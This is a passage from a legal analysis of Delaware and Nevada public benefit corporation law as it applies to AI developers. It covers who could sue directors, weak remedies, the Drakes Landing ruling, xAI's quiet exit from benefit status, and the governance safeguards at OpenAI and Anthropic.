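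Google might therefore gain from a suit that kept a new Claude model off the market. A suit with that motive could still protect hospitals if the model was dangerous. But judges can refuse to let a shareholder with conflicting interests represent the company, and a competitor is an obvious candidate for refusal. Google and Amazon also have easier ways to pressure Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them on computing.

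The co-founders control the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose, and two co-founders sit on the board, so they are more likely to be defendants than plaintiffs.

Some of Anthropic's other shares belong to holders with a public purpose, the largest of which is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It received 846.8 million shares, more than three times a 2% stake in the company. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026), so for the fund to sue, Anthropic's board would in effect have to authorize a suit against itself.

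Charities also own some stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cast the votes of charitable shareholders. Lichtenberg counts about 4.6 million shares that Amodei votes this way but no longer owns. The shares are in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity whose donors recommend where the money goes. At the first day's closing price, they were worth about $447 million, more than 200 times the minimum stake.

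A proxy transfers votes, not ownership, so these charities may still be able to sue unless they have agreed not to. Their public purpose suits them to the role in one respect. But a charity that runs donor-advised funds depends on its donors' goodwill and would hesitate to sue the company of such a wealthy donor.

Pension funds and other investors with stakes in many companies might have a financial reason to sue. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic, hospital chains and insurers could lose more from a wave of attacks on hospitals than it gained from Anthropic's profits. McRitchie's similar argument failed against Meta, an ordinary company, but a fund suing a PBC's directors could point directly to the harm to hospitals. Its managers would still have to explain to pensioners why they were spending money on a case that would pay the fund nothing.

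Employees may be better placed to sue than any of these investors. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR. Even if that figure includes the co-founders' stakes, the rest averages more than $10 million a person. Some of this equity is options and unvested shares, which don't count as stock that an employee owns, and individual holdings vary widely. But many employees can probably meet the threshold alone, possibly including people who tested the model and warned against releasing it.

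Employees would be suing their own employer, and much of their wealth is tied to its share price. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that stakes this large could influence how the staff approach safety decisions. He also thinks founders and employees might ally against the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model's release for more tests.

A former safety researcher who has kept the stock would be freer to sue, with no job to lose. The researcher would also know what to look for, and may have joined the company because of its mission. But confidentiality obligations could limit what goes into the complaint, so even this plaintiff might have to begin by asking for the board's minutes.

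## What a court could order, and what courts have done

Suppose a former safety researcher still owns enough stock to sue the Delaware developer whose model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network. She obtains the board's minutes, which show that the directors discussed revenue for an hour and never mentioned hospitals. Even if she proves a breach, the directors will almost certainly pay nothing, and she can realistically expect at most an order requiring them to reconsider.

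### Why directors rarely pay damages

A Nevada benefit corporation doesn't pay damages for failing to create its public benefit, under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Actions or claims against benefit corporations, directors or officers* (2022). This closely follows the model legislation that Penn State reproduces. The rule takes little away from plaintiffs, because almost everyone who may bring a benefit enforcement proceeding sues on the company's behalf, and a company gains nothing by paying damages to itself.

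More important, the Nevada Revised Statutes free directors and officers from damages for the company's failure to pursue or create the benefit, and for anything they did while properly performing their duty to consider. Read literally, this doesn't protect a director who never considered the hospitals. That director didn't perform the duty, and the plaintiff would be suing over that omission, not over the company's failure. But Nevada's general company law closes most of this gap, because it requires intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law before a director is personally liable. So only a director who knew of the duty and deliberately ignored it would be at risk.

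Delaware law reaches nearly the same result less directly. Section 102(b)(7) of its General Corporation Law permits exculpation clauses but doesn't let them cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. The researcher would therefore want to argue that the failure to balance was disloyal or in bad faith. But under Section 365(c), if the directors had no conflict of interest, their failure to balance counts as neither, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo conclude that a plaintiff in this position would have to seek an injunction instead of money.

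Section 365(c) also applies to section 145, which lets a company cover its directors' legal costs if they acted in good faith. Directors who neglected the balance can therefore usually have the company pay their lawyers.

A plaintiff might still win damages, because section 365(c) doesn't mention knowing violations of the law. Suppose the minutes recorded a lawyer reminding the board of the balancing duty and the chair replying that the board would ignore it. The plaintiff could argue that the directors knowingly violated section 365(a). A judge might well conclude that the legislature meant to rule out damages for any failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest. A company could settle the question by stating in its charter that a failure to balance is disloyal, but few directors would accept that risk.

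The amount of damages would be another problem, because damages in a derivative suit compensate the company, and the release earned this company a billion dollars. The hospitals' losses would count only if they cost the company money through fines, settlements or canceled contracts.

Directors with a personal financial interest in a decision face a much greater risk of liability. If four of them own the data center business that gains $40 million from an early launch, section 365(c) no longer protects them, and an exculpation clause doesn't cover disloyalty. A court could make them hand over their profit, but a shareholder of an ordinary company could win the same remedy.

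### Why a judge can't easily order a better balance

An exculpation clause removes only damages, so a court can still grant an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop, or a declaration, which formally states that someone broke a duty. Nevada's chapter neither lists nor excludes these remedies.

Injunctions work best against a single, definite act. The judge in the Craigslist case could cancel the poison pill, and a judge could also block a merger or delay a release. Under Nevada's chapter, the easiest order to enforce would be one requiring a company to post its annual benefit report by a set date, because anyone could check whether it had.

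A court would find it harder to order the directors to balance differently. If the judge told them to give hospitals more weight, the judge would have no legal basis for saying how much more and no way to tell whether they had obeyed, because section 365(a) contains no weights. An order to delay for three months would be clear enough, but the judge would then be making the decision that the statute gives to the board. The most likely order would therefore bar the company from selling the model until the directors have informed themselves about the danger and voted again, which they could do in an afternoon without changing their decision.

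This difficulty arises partly because most charters are worded vaguely. If a bakery's charter promised bread deliveries, a judge could easily order the bakery to make them.

A declaration would make a second breach riskier for the directors, although it would not force them to do anything. If they ignored the hospitals again after a judge had explained their duty, they could hardly deny knowing about it, and a knowing violation is one of the few things that can lead to damages in Nevada.

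A plaintiff can also win and still owe a large legal bill. A Nevada court may reimburse expenses, including attorney's fees, but the statute doesn't define its condition, "without justification", or specify who pays, and the judge may refuse even when the plaintiff has met that condition. Reimbursement also doesn't reward lawyers for the risk of losing. Delaware's PBC subchapter has no rule on fees. Delaware courts can generally make a company pay the lawyers of a shareholder whose suit benefited it, but the researcher might struggle to show that delaying a profitable product benefited the company.

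### Delaware's first ruling

Delaware's statute was almost 13 years old before a judge explained what it requires of directors. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery did so on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, so Dorff's report that no such opinion existed is now out of date. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, there had been no direct case law on PBCs before this decision.

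The company was MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students. It tried and failed to raise equity in late 2024. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and it was about to fall short. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They offered $15 million. One day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock at $2.25 a share. Investors in MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had paid $15.50 a share. Full conversion would give the two firms nearly 85% of the company.

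Tilden Park had chosen two of the nine directors, and neither voted on the deal. The rest of the board approved its outline and appointed a committee of three independent directors to examine it. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and then approved the financing, which had grown to about $28 million. The agreements let the two firms choose a majority of the board. The shareholders never voted, although the plaintiffs alleged that MPower's chief executive and its lawyers had recommended a shareholder vote (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

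Current and former shareholders sued the committee members for breach of duty, and the two investment firms for helping them commit it. They relied on the *Revlon* duty and complained mainly that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price.

Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again. He rejected the *Revlon* duty for PBC directors because that duty contradicts their duty to balance. A court might still review a sale of control more strictly than other decisions, by asking whether the board's balancing fell outside a "range of reasonableness". Cook called this test "PBC enhanced scrutiny" but didn't decide whether it applies, because section 365(b) already protected the committee. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested and hadn't alleged enough to show that they were uninformed.

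The ruling supports the view that a PBC's board could accept a lower bid from a buyer who would keep the safety team. But Morrison Foerster notes that the judge didn't need the conclusion about *Revlon* to dismiss the case, so it doesn't bind later judges. PBC status may not have changed the result. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes Cook's remark that the claim would "almost certainly" have failed under section 144 too. That section, which Delaware amended in 2025, protects certain deals that independent directors approve, in ordinary companies as well as PBCs.

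The case also did not test whether the committee had done any balancing. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, without a trial, and according to Morrison Foerster the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that no balancing had taken place, but Cook held that they had raised this too late and offered no facts to support it. Cooley says the defendants won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the defendants had shown that any balancing took place.

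Two points in the opinion would make the researcher's suit harder. The first concerns what it means to be informed. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a plaintiff must allege facts showing that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests in the balance. Morrison Foerster notes that, on this reasoning, a director might escape liability by having considered just one of them. A board that studied revenue and ignored the hospitals would then be safe. Cooley reads the decision differently and warns that a record covering only the financial side leaves directors exposed. Cooley's reading fits the statute better, since nobody can balance one interest by itself, but defendants will argue for the other.

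Cook's opinion also narrows the "ordinary, sound judgment" part of section 365(b) to a question of waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower got money it urgently needed, so the financing wasn't waste. By that measure, releasing a model that earns a billion dollars can't be waste either, even if it endangers hospitals, because waste depends only on what the company received. A later judge might adapt the test for a case about harm to the public, but for now it gives directors an excellent defense.

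### From the first letter to the judgment

The researcher did well to start with the minutes. Cook twice pointed out that the MPower plaintiffs hadn't asked for the company's records before they sued. But getting the minutes took time, and the model has now been on sale for two months.

The shareholder must next ask the board to sue its own members or explain why asking would be futile. The limits on damages make futility hard to show, even though she isn't seeking money. The National Law Review describes the same obstacle under Nevada law. Shareholders of Tenet Healthcare, a Nevada corporation, alleged that a scheme to pay bribes for patient referrals had continued after the company signed an integrity agreement with the federal government. In 2020 a Texas appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because they hadn't met Nevada's pleading requirement. Their allegation was much stronger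 than hers, which concerns an hour's silence about hospitals.

If she asks, the board will refuse, and courts generally judge such a refusal under the business judgment rule. She might avoid having to ask by suing in her own name, since section 367 refers to individual suits as well as derivative ones. She would argue that every shareholder of a PBC is entitled to a board that balances the interests the statute lists. It is unclear whether a judge would accept this.

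After the MPower ruling, her lawyer will make sure the complaint covers all three interests. The directors ignored the people in the hospitals and the public benefit in the charter. They also neglected the shareholders' financial interests by never asking what the hospitals' lawsuits might cost. The company will move to dismiss, but suppose the judge lets the case continue.

She then asks for a preliminary injunction to stop sales until the trial. She has to show that she will probably win, that waiting would cause harm no later judgment could repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm from stopping sales. The harm from an attack on a hospital would certainly be irreparable, but the hospital isn't a party to the case, and stopping sales would cost the company about $83 million a month in revenue. A judge would normally also require her to put up security to compensate the company if the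 injunction was a mistake. Few people with $3 million of stock could cover even one month of lost revenue, so the model stays on sale.

A year later she wins at trial. The judge declares that the directors breached their duty, awards no damages because of the exculpation clause, and orders them to reconsider. The board reads a ten-page memo about hospitals and votes to keep selling the model. The directors are now informed and disinterested, so section 365(b) protects the new vote. By then the company has probably released a more capable model.

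Even so, the suit would have put the testers' warnings in the court record, where journalists and regulators could probably read them, and the board would be unlikely to skip the subject next time. The researcher would have had a better chance if she had learned of the vote before the release, because a judge can delay a launch for a few weeks much more easily than withdraw a product that millions of people use.

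### Why there are so few cases

*Drakes Landing* appears to be the only decision under either statute that applies the duties of a benefit corporation's directors. In mid-2020 the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* noted that Delaware's courts had not yet had reason to rule on benefit corporations. The law firms' accounts of *Drakes Landing* don't mention section 367, perhaps because the plaintiffs wanted a better price and weren't trying to enforce the balancing requirement, so the section's ownership threshold seems to be untested. A web search in early December 2026 found no decision that applies Nevada's benefit corporation chapter, but this is weak evidence because many trial court rulings never appear online.

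Better-known lawsuits don't fill the gap. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* concerned an ordinary company, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned promises about its nonprofit.

In 2015, the newness of benefit corporations was a good explanation for the lack of case law. It is a weaker one now that the Delaware and Nevada statutes are more than 12 years old. It applies better to large companies, because PBCs with thousands of shareholders are recent.

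The Grunin Center notes that most social enterprises are privately held. Their shareholders are often founders, friends and a few funds, who can settle disputes or sell their shares without going to court. But MPower was also privately held, and its shareholders sued once they stood to lose most of their stake.

The ownership threshold probably explains little about small companies, since nearly all the owners of a ten-owner business hold more than 2%. It explains more about a company as large as Anthropic was before its listing.

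Nobody can rule out that directors are rarely sued because they rarely breach their duties. For the reporting duty, the evidence is against that explanation, since most early benefit corporations broke this simple rule and hardly anyone seems to have sued. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, doubted that the rule could work while most states' statutes lacked specific requirements and effective enforcement.

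Weak remedies best explain why only one case has reached a ruling. A plaintiff who wins gets no money, the lawyer gets at most a fee, and the board may make the same decision again. That one case fits this explanation, because its plaintiffs had a large financial loss and weren't asking for more public benefit. People who want a company to do more for the public have the same right to sue but much less reason to do so.

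So the lack of cases is poor evidence that boards are keeping their promises. It also doesn't prove that the duty has no effect, since a warning from a company's lawyer or a threatened suit can change a decision without leaving a public record. Directors can safely conclude that the risk of losing such a case has been very low so far.

The MPower ruling may keep it low. Akerman, another law firm, advises boards to document how they balanced the interests and advises defendants to exploit gaps in the complaint. Future plaintiffs will write better complaints, but boards will also keep better records of their decisions.

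Anthropic's listing should help show which explanation is right, because it made the ownership threshold much easier to meet but did not improve the remedies. If Anthropic makes a bitterly disputed release in the next few years and still nobody sues over the balance, the threshold will no longer plausibly explain the lack of lawsuits.

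## How a company drops the status, and how xAI did

At trial, the researcher won an order for the board to inform itself and vote again. The order would help only if the developer is still a PBC when the directors meet, and its owners could delete the public benefit from the charter first. The directors would then have nothing to balance and could approve further sales on financial grounds alone. Whether the owners can do this depends mainly on how many of them must agree, and Delaware has lowered that number twice.

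### How Delaware lowered the vote

In 2013 the Delaware General Assembly made PBC status very hard to acquire and fairly hard to give up. A company needed a 90% vote to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares of every class to delete or change its public benefit. Non-voting shares counted in both votes.

The 2013 act also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who didn't support their company becoming a PBC. They could ask the Court of Chancery to set the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it. Even holders of listed shares got this right, though Delaware denies it to them in many mergers, where they can sell on the stock exchange instead. Shareholders who opposed dropping PBC status got no appraisal rights.

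This imbalance had a plausible reason. People who bought shares in an ordinary company expected its directors to work for their returns, and the high vote requirement made that harder for the other owners to change. But people who bought shares in a PBC for its mission also had expectations, and they got a lower vote requirement and no way to cash out.

The exit vote covered charter amendments and some mergers, but not a sale of the company's assets. It applied to a merger only if the other company was not a PBC or similar entity and its charter also lacked the identical public benefit. Read literally, this let an AI developer merge into a PBC with an unrelated public benefit, such as free concerts, without the two-thirds vote.

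The 90% requirement lasted two years. Because it counted all outstanding shares, not voting had the same effect as voting no, and in a company with thousands of small investors, the holders of more than a tenth of the shares may fail to vote. In 2015 the legislature lowered the vote for joining to two-thirds. It also withdrew appraisal rights from holders of listed or widely held shares, which made conversion easier for large companies to plan because they no longer had to estimate how many shareholders they would have to buy out. The vote for leaving stayed at two-thirds, but only of the voting shares, so holders of non-voting stock could no longer vote on it.

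In 2020 the legislature repealed all of these rules. Section 363 of the Delaware Code, which used to contain them, now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. A company now adopts or drops the status under the ordinary rule for charter amendments, which requires the board to propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve it. Holders of a class of shares generally vote separately only if the amendment would harm the rights of that class.

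The best argument for the repeal is that it helps listed companies become PBCs, since a majority is much easier to win than two-thirds. An easier exit also makes investors more willing to approve the change, because they can reverse it. A company that wants a harder exit can still require a higher vote in its certificate. But founders have to think of this themselves, and the repeal left existing PBCs that had relied on the statutory vote with no replacement for it.

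Even lawyers can overlook the change. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a late-2024 article by the law firm Farrell Fritz, still described the two-thirds vote on mergers as Delaware law.

| | Delaware, 2013 | Delaware, 2015 to 2020 | Delaware since 2020 | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to join | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of voting shares | Majority of voting shares | Two-thirds of every class |
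| Vote to leave | Two-thirds of every class | Two-thirds of voting shares | Majority of voting shares | Two-thirds of every class |
| Non-voting shares count | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Buyout for dissenters on joining | Yes | Yes, unless shares are listed or widely held | No | Yes |
| Buyout for dissenters on leaving | No | No | No | No |

The table covers joining and leaving by charter amendment. Anthropic dates from 2021 and OpenAI Group from 2025, so the statute has never required more than an ordinary majority vote for either to drop the status.

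### Nevada's minimum status vote

Nevada still requires a supermajority to drop the status. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, a benefit corporation gives up the status by deleting from its articles the statement that it is a benefit corporation. The deletion needs the minimum status vote, which is two-thirds of the votes of every class and series of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote. The two-thirds is a share of all the votes that holders could cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

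On paper, Nevada's rule is much harder to meet than Delaware's. Suppose an AI developer has 100 million shares. The founders hold 70 million ordinary shares, investors hold 20 million preferred shares, and employees and a charity hold 10 million non-voting shares. In Delaware the founders' votes would be enough to approve an exit, unless the certificate gave someone else a veto. In Nevada the founders would also need two-thirds of the preferred shares and two-thirds of the non-voting shares. Holders of just over 3.3 million non-voting shares, about a thirtieth of the company's shares, could block the exit.

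But the rule protects only shareholders. Nevada's chapter doesn't require the company to warn the public, hold a hearing or get an official's approval. The company files the amendment with the secretary of state, where anyone can look it up. Nevada's general company law also lets shareholders act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice to the others. If a few people hold enough shares of every class, they can end the status quickly, and the remaining shareholders may not find out until later.

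A listed company couldn't drop the status so quietly, because federal securities law requires it to tell its shareholders what they are voting on and to publish the result. That safeguard comes from the listing, not the benefit corporation statutes.

Nevada treats dissenting shareholders much as Delaware did in 2013. A shareholder who objects when a company becomes a benefit corporation can require it to buy their shares at market value, but one who invested for the mission has no such right if the company later drops the status. Shares in a private company can also be very hard to sell.

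A shareholder could try suing over the decision to drop the status. The directors who propose it still owe the duties of a benefit corporation's board, but they can easily say that the status was deterring investors whose money the company needed for its mission. In Delaware, section 365(b) would very probably protect that decision.

Once the amendment dropping the status takes effect, a Nevada company will "cease to be subject to this chapter". The statute doesn't address claims over earlier breaches, such as a suit already under way or one over a report that was due the month before. A judge might let such a claim continue, since a company shouldn't be able to erase a breach by changing its articles. But the judge would have no legal basis for ordering the company to consider hospitals in future, and these suits can affect little besides future conduct.

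### Ways out besides deletion

A company can also keep the status and change its stated public benefit. In Delaware this takes the same majority vote as any other charter amendment, and it attracts less attention than dropping the status would because the company is still a PBC afterward. Anthropic has reworded its public benefit once and remained a PBC. An owner with worse intentions could replace a commitment to AI safety with one to computer lessons in schools.

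A Nevada company needs the minimum status vote to add, change or delete a specific benefit. It can't reword the general benefit, which comes from the statute, so xAI could not have weakened that purpose while remaining a benefit corporation.

A company can also drop the status through a merger. Nevada requires the minimum status vote for any merger, exchange or conversion that would end the status, while Delaware now requires only the vote that any other company would need. Shareholders who object to a merger may have appraisal rights, but these are a poor remedy for someone who cares about the mission, since they pay only for the shares. They can even leave such a shareholder worse off, because new legislation in Nevada makes appraisal rights the only remedy for private shareholders who have them, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025).

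Until 2022, a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every shareholder to convert directly into a company of another state. It now needs a majority, so a PBC could move to Nevada and become an ordinary corporation there. A Nevada benefit corporation moving to Delaware would need the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares if the move ended its benefit status.

The last route is to sell the business and leave the benefit corporation as a shell. Nevada requires the minimum status vote before a company disposes of all or substantially all of its property outside the usual course of business. This rule works better for a bakery, which owns little besides its oven and premises, than for an AI developer, whose most valuable asset may be a few hundred researchers who can resign without a vote.

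Inflection AI, a smaller developer that was also a PBC, came close to this in March 2024. Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection continued as a PBC with a different business. The people who had been building its models moved to an ordinary corporation without Inflection having to amend its charter.

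### Companies that joined, and the missing count of those that left

Laureate Education, which runs universities, became a PBC in 2015, while a small group of investors still controlled it. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, was the first listed company to convert. Its shareholders cast nearly all their votes for the change in January 2021, and the conversion took effect that February. The drug maker United Therapeutics converted later that year.

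Veeva's majority would probably have met the two-thirds requirement that Delaware had repealed six months earlier. It might still have fallen short under the original rule, which required 90% of all outstanding shares in each class. The lower threshold may have had more effect on whether boards were willing to risk a public defeat than on the results of the votes they held.

No one seems to have counted the companies that have dropped benefit corporation status. The lapsed companies on Colorado's register suggest that many benefit corporations disappear because the business fails, not because they decide to abandon their mission. A private company that drops the status on purpose has no reason to announce it. xAI's change became public only because someone obtained the filings, so others may have gone unnoticed.

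### xAI's 14 months

X.AI Corp. was incorporated in Nevada on March 9, 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal, shows that by the evening of April 14 the company had filed only an initial list and its articles as a for-profit corporation. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI began as a standard for-profit and became a benefit corporation by amending its charter that April. If both sources are right, it amended the charter in the second half of the month.

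The press learned of the status much later, from another document. The Information's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* relied on a filing from late November 2023. That filing may have repeated a purpose xAI adopted in April, or the April date may be wrong. So xAI was a benefit corporation for a little over a year, or possibly less than six months. The 14 months are counted from its incorporation as a company.

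By May 9, 2024, xAI had ended the status with another amendment. If xAI's fiscal year was the calendar year, Nevada's 120-day deadline for its first annual benefit report fell on April 29, ten days earlier. CNBC found that xAI had failed to deliver such reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation* recounts that he wanted to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In November 2024, six months after dropping the status, xAI also sued OpenAI and described itself as a "Nevada benefit corporation", according to the Future of Life Institute. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk".

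Outsiders made the same mistake. Farrell Fritz wondered whether the venture capital firms putting $5 billion into xAI in late 2024 had overlooked its status as a benefit corporation, but xAI had already dropped that status. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation.

In January 2025, Strether came close to discovering that xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status. *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal* (Strether, 2025) asked why xAI's chatbot, Grok, never mentioned the company's legal duty to the public. Strether looked for xAI's articles of incorporation but couldn't get them, and found that Nevada's portal had no way to search for benefit corporations. He concluded that xAI's charter still bound it to contribute to the public good, and wished that "some enterprising reporter" would ask for the document.

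The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) obtained the records, and CNBC reported the change in August 2025, 15 months after xAI stopped being a benefit corporation. Nevada requires every share certificate of a benefit corporation to state its status conspicuously, but the state's benefit corporation chapter has no rule for notifying anyone when that status ends.

In March 2025, xAI merged with X, Musk's social media platform. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 at a reported value of about $250 billion, according to an article published by the advocacy group Encode. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company took its new name that July.

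The legal entity kept an older name. When the business sued Minnesota's attorney general later that month, the plaintiff was xAI, LLC, according to *Grok Creator SpaceXAI Sues Minnesota AG to Stop Ban on Nudification* (Pearl, 2026). An LLC is a limited liability company, and Nevada's benefit corporation chapter covers only corporations. If xAI, LLC is a Nevada company, it would have to become a corporation before it could regain benefit corporation status.

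xAI ended its commitment before these mergers, and doing so may have made them simpler. A benefit corporation merging into an ordinary company would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of shares for each merger, including any class without voting rights.

### What nobody outside xAI knows

The filings show that xAI had the status and gave it up. Public accounts of the filings don't report who voted, how many shares they held or why they wanted to drop the status. Nevada law required approval by two-thirds of every class of shares, so xAI's shareholders presumably approved the amendment by at least that margin.

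According to CNBC, even Musk's lawyer appeared to be unaware of the change. That is the most charitable explanation of the court filings, and quite a likely one, since lawyers often copy a description of their client from one document to the next. If so, xAI had dropped its legal commitment to the public without telling the lawyer who was praising it in court. Alternatively, someone may have known the description was false and left it in because it helped the case against OpenAI. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

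xAI's reasons for dropping the status are just as uncertain. It announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, so investors may have asked it to become an ordinary corporation. The first annual report had probably just fallen due, and dropping the status meant xAI wouldn't have to write another. Or Musk may have decided the label was useless. The funding round is probably the best guess, because companies often tidy up their charters before taking new money. But investors had put billions into other benefit corporations, and Farrell Fritz's article suggests that the status hadn't troubled xAI's later backers, even when outsiders thought it was still in force.

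CNBC also raised xAI's effect on the environment. A month after dropping the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its Memphis data center, and the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised were not in place by August 2025. Keeping the status would not necessarily have prevented this, because a benefit corporation's directors could have considered the neighbors and still approved the turbines, and air pollution law applied to xAI either way.

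xAI doesn't appear to have explained its decision in public. Musk had a good opportunity in April 2026, when he testified in his case against OpenAI. Under questioning he agreed that xAI is a for-profit business, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, whose report of that day's testimony mentions no question about the abandoned status. The answer would have been equally true while xAI was a benefit corporation. OpenAI's lawyer also asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported, and accepted that this applied to xAI.

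### Why two-thirds protected so little

xAI left under the stricter of the two statutes. The minimum status vote could have stopped it only if people who wanted to keep the status held more than a third of at least one class of shares.

That is unlikely in a company that a founder controls. Suppose a founder owns 55% of the only class of stock and friendly investment funds own another 20%. Their combined 75% exceeds two-thirds, so the other shareholders can't stop them. Separate classes offer limited protection, because the lead investor in a funding round often buys much of the series issued in it. A fund that must earn a return for its clients will seldom use its veto to preserve a limit on profit, particularly against a founder whose next company it hopes to invest in.

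Employees are more likely to care about the mission, but much of their stake may be in options, which don't carry a vote until employees exercise them. The shares they then get are often of the same class as the founder's, so the founder outvotes them. The hospitals and everyone else the promise was supposed to help have no vote.

A supermajority is more useful when the founder wants to keep the promise and outside investors don't. Under Nevada's two-thirds rule, a founder with 34% of a single class could block a vote to drop the status, while under Delaware's rule the same founder would lose once investors had a majority of the votes and a board willing to propose the change. Etsy's shareholders forced it to drop its plan to become a PBC before it had the status. Nevada's rule would make the most difference to a listed company that came under the same pressure with the status already in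 its charter.

Nevada's wording also allows a simple way to bind a founder. Because two-thirds of every class must approve, a company could create a class with a single non-voting share and give that share to an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit could then veto an exit, a merger that ended the status or a change to any specific benefit. There is no sign that xAI did this. In Delaware, a company has to write such a veto into its own certificate, and the veto binds the founder only if the founder can't replace its holder.

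## What OpenAI and Anthropic have added to the status

As far as is publicly known, no independent body had a say in whether xAI stayed a benefit corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both issued special shares that let a body with a public purpose choose directors, and OpenAI has also made promises to two states. Benefit corporation law requires none of these measures, and an ordinary company could adopt most of them. The table sorts the main safeguards by where they come from.

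| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| PBC statute | Balancing duty; report to shareholders every two years; shareholder suits over the balance | The same |
| Charter | The mission; a rule that only the mission counts on safety and security; Class N shares, which appoint directors | The stated public benefit; Class T, F and E shares |
| Separate body | OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
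| Agreement with a government | Conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware | None comparable |

### OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Its first plan for replacing the subsidiary with a PBC would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little control over the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general. The recapitalization it completed in October 2025 removed the cap and gave investors ordinary stock, but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

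The foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. A 26% stake wouldn't normally be enough to choose the board, but the foundation also holds OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. (Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, generally have no votes.) *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum with California confirms the foundation's power to appoint and remove every director.

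Section 365 lets directors give up profit for the mission, but in most PBCs the shareholders can then vote them out. This is one of the main weaknesses of PBC status. OpenAI's structure fixes it, because the investors who own about three-quarters of the company cannot appoint a more profit-minded board.

However, the foundation has a financial stake in OpenAI's decisions. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation, which owns 26%, would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could therefore prefer an early release for entirely charitable reasons. Many of them also sit on the PBC's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

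OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

### The attorneys general and charity law

A charity must use its assets for its stated purposes. It has no shareholders to enforce this duty, so state law gives that job mainly to the attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both states had reason to examine the recapitalization. They had to consider whether the charity was giving up too much of its property, including its control of the company.

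Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions that include the following:

- the PBC keeps the nonprofit's mission, and its directors consider only that mission on safety and security issues;
- the foundation keeps its power over the PBC's board;
- the Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds;
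- OpenAI gives 21 days' notice before it changes its mission or who controls it;
- OpenAI reports to the public every year.

The notice period addresses a problem with xAI's exit, which the public learned of 15 months late. With three weeks' notice, an attorney general could ask OpenAI for its reasons and go to court before the change took effect. The attorney general couldn't veto the change and would need a legal ground to challenge it. Charity law would probably provide one, because control of the PBC is among the nonprofit's most valuable assets.

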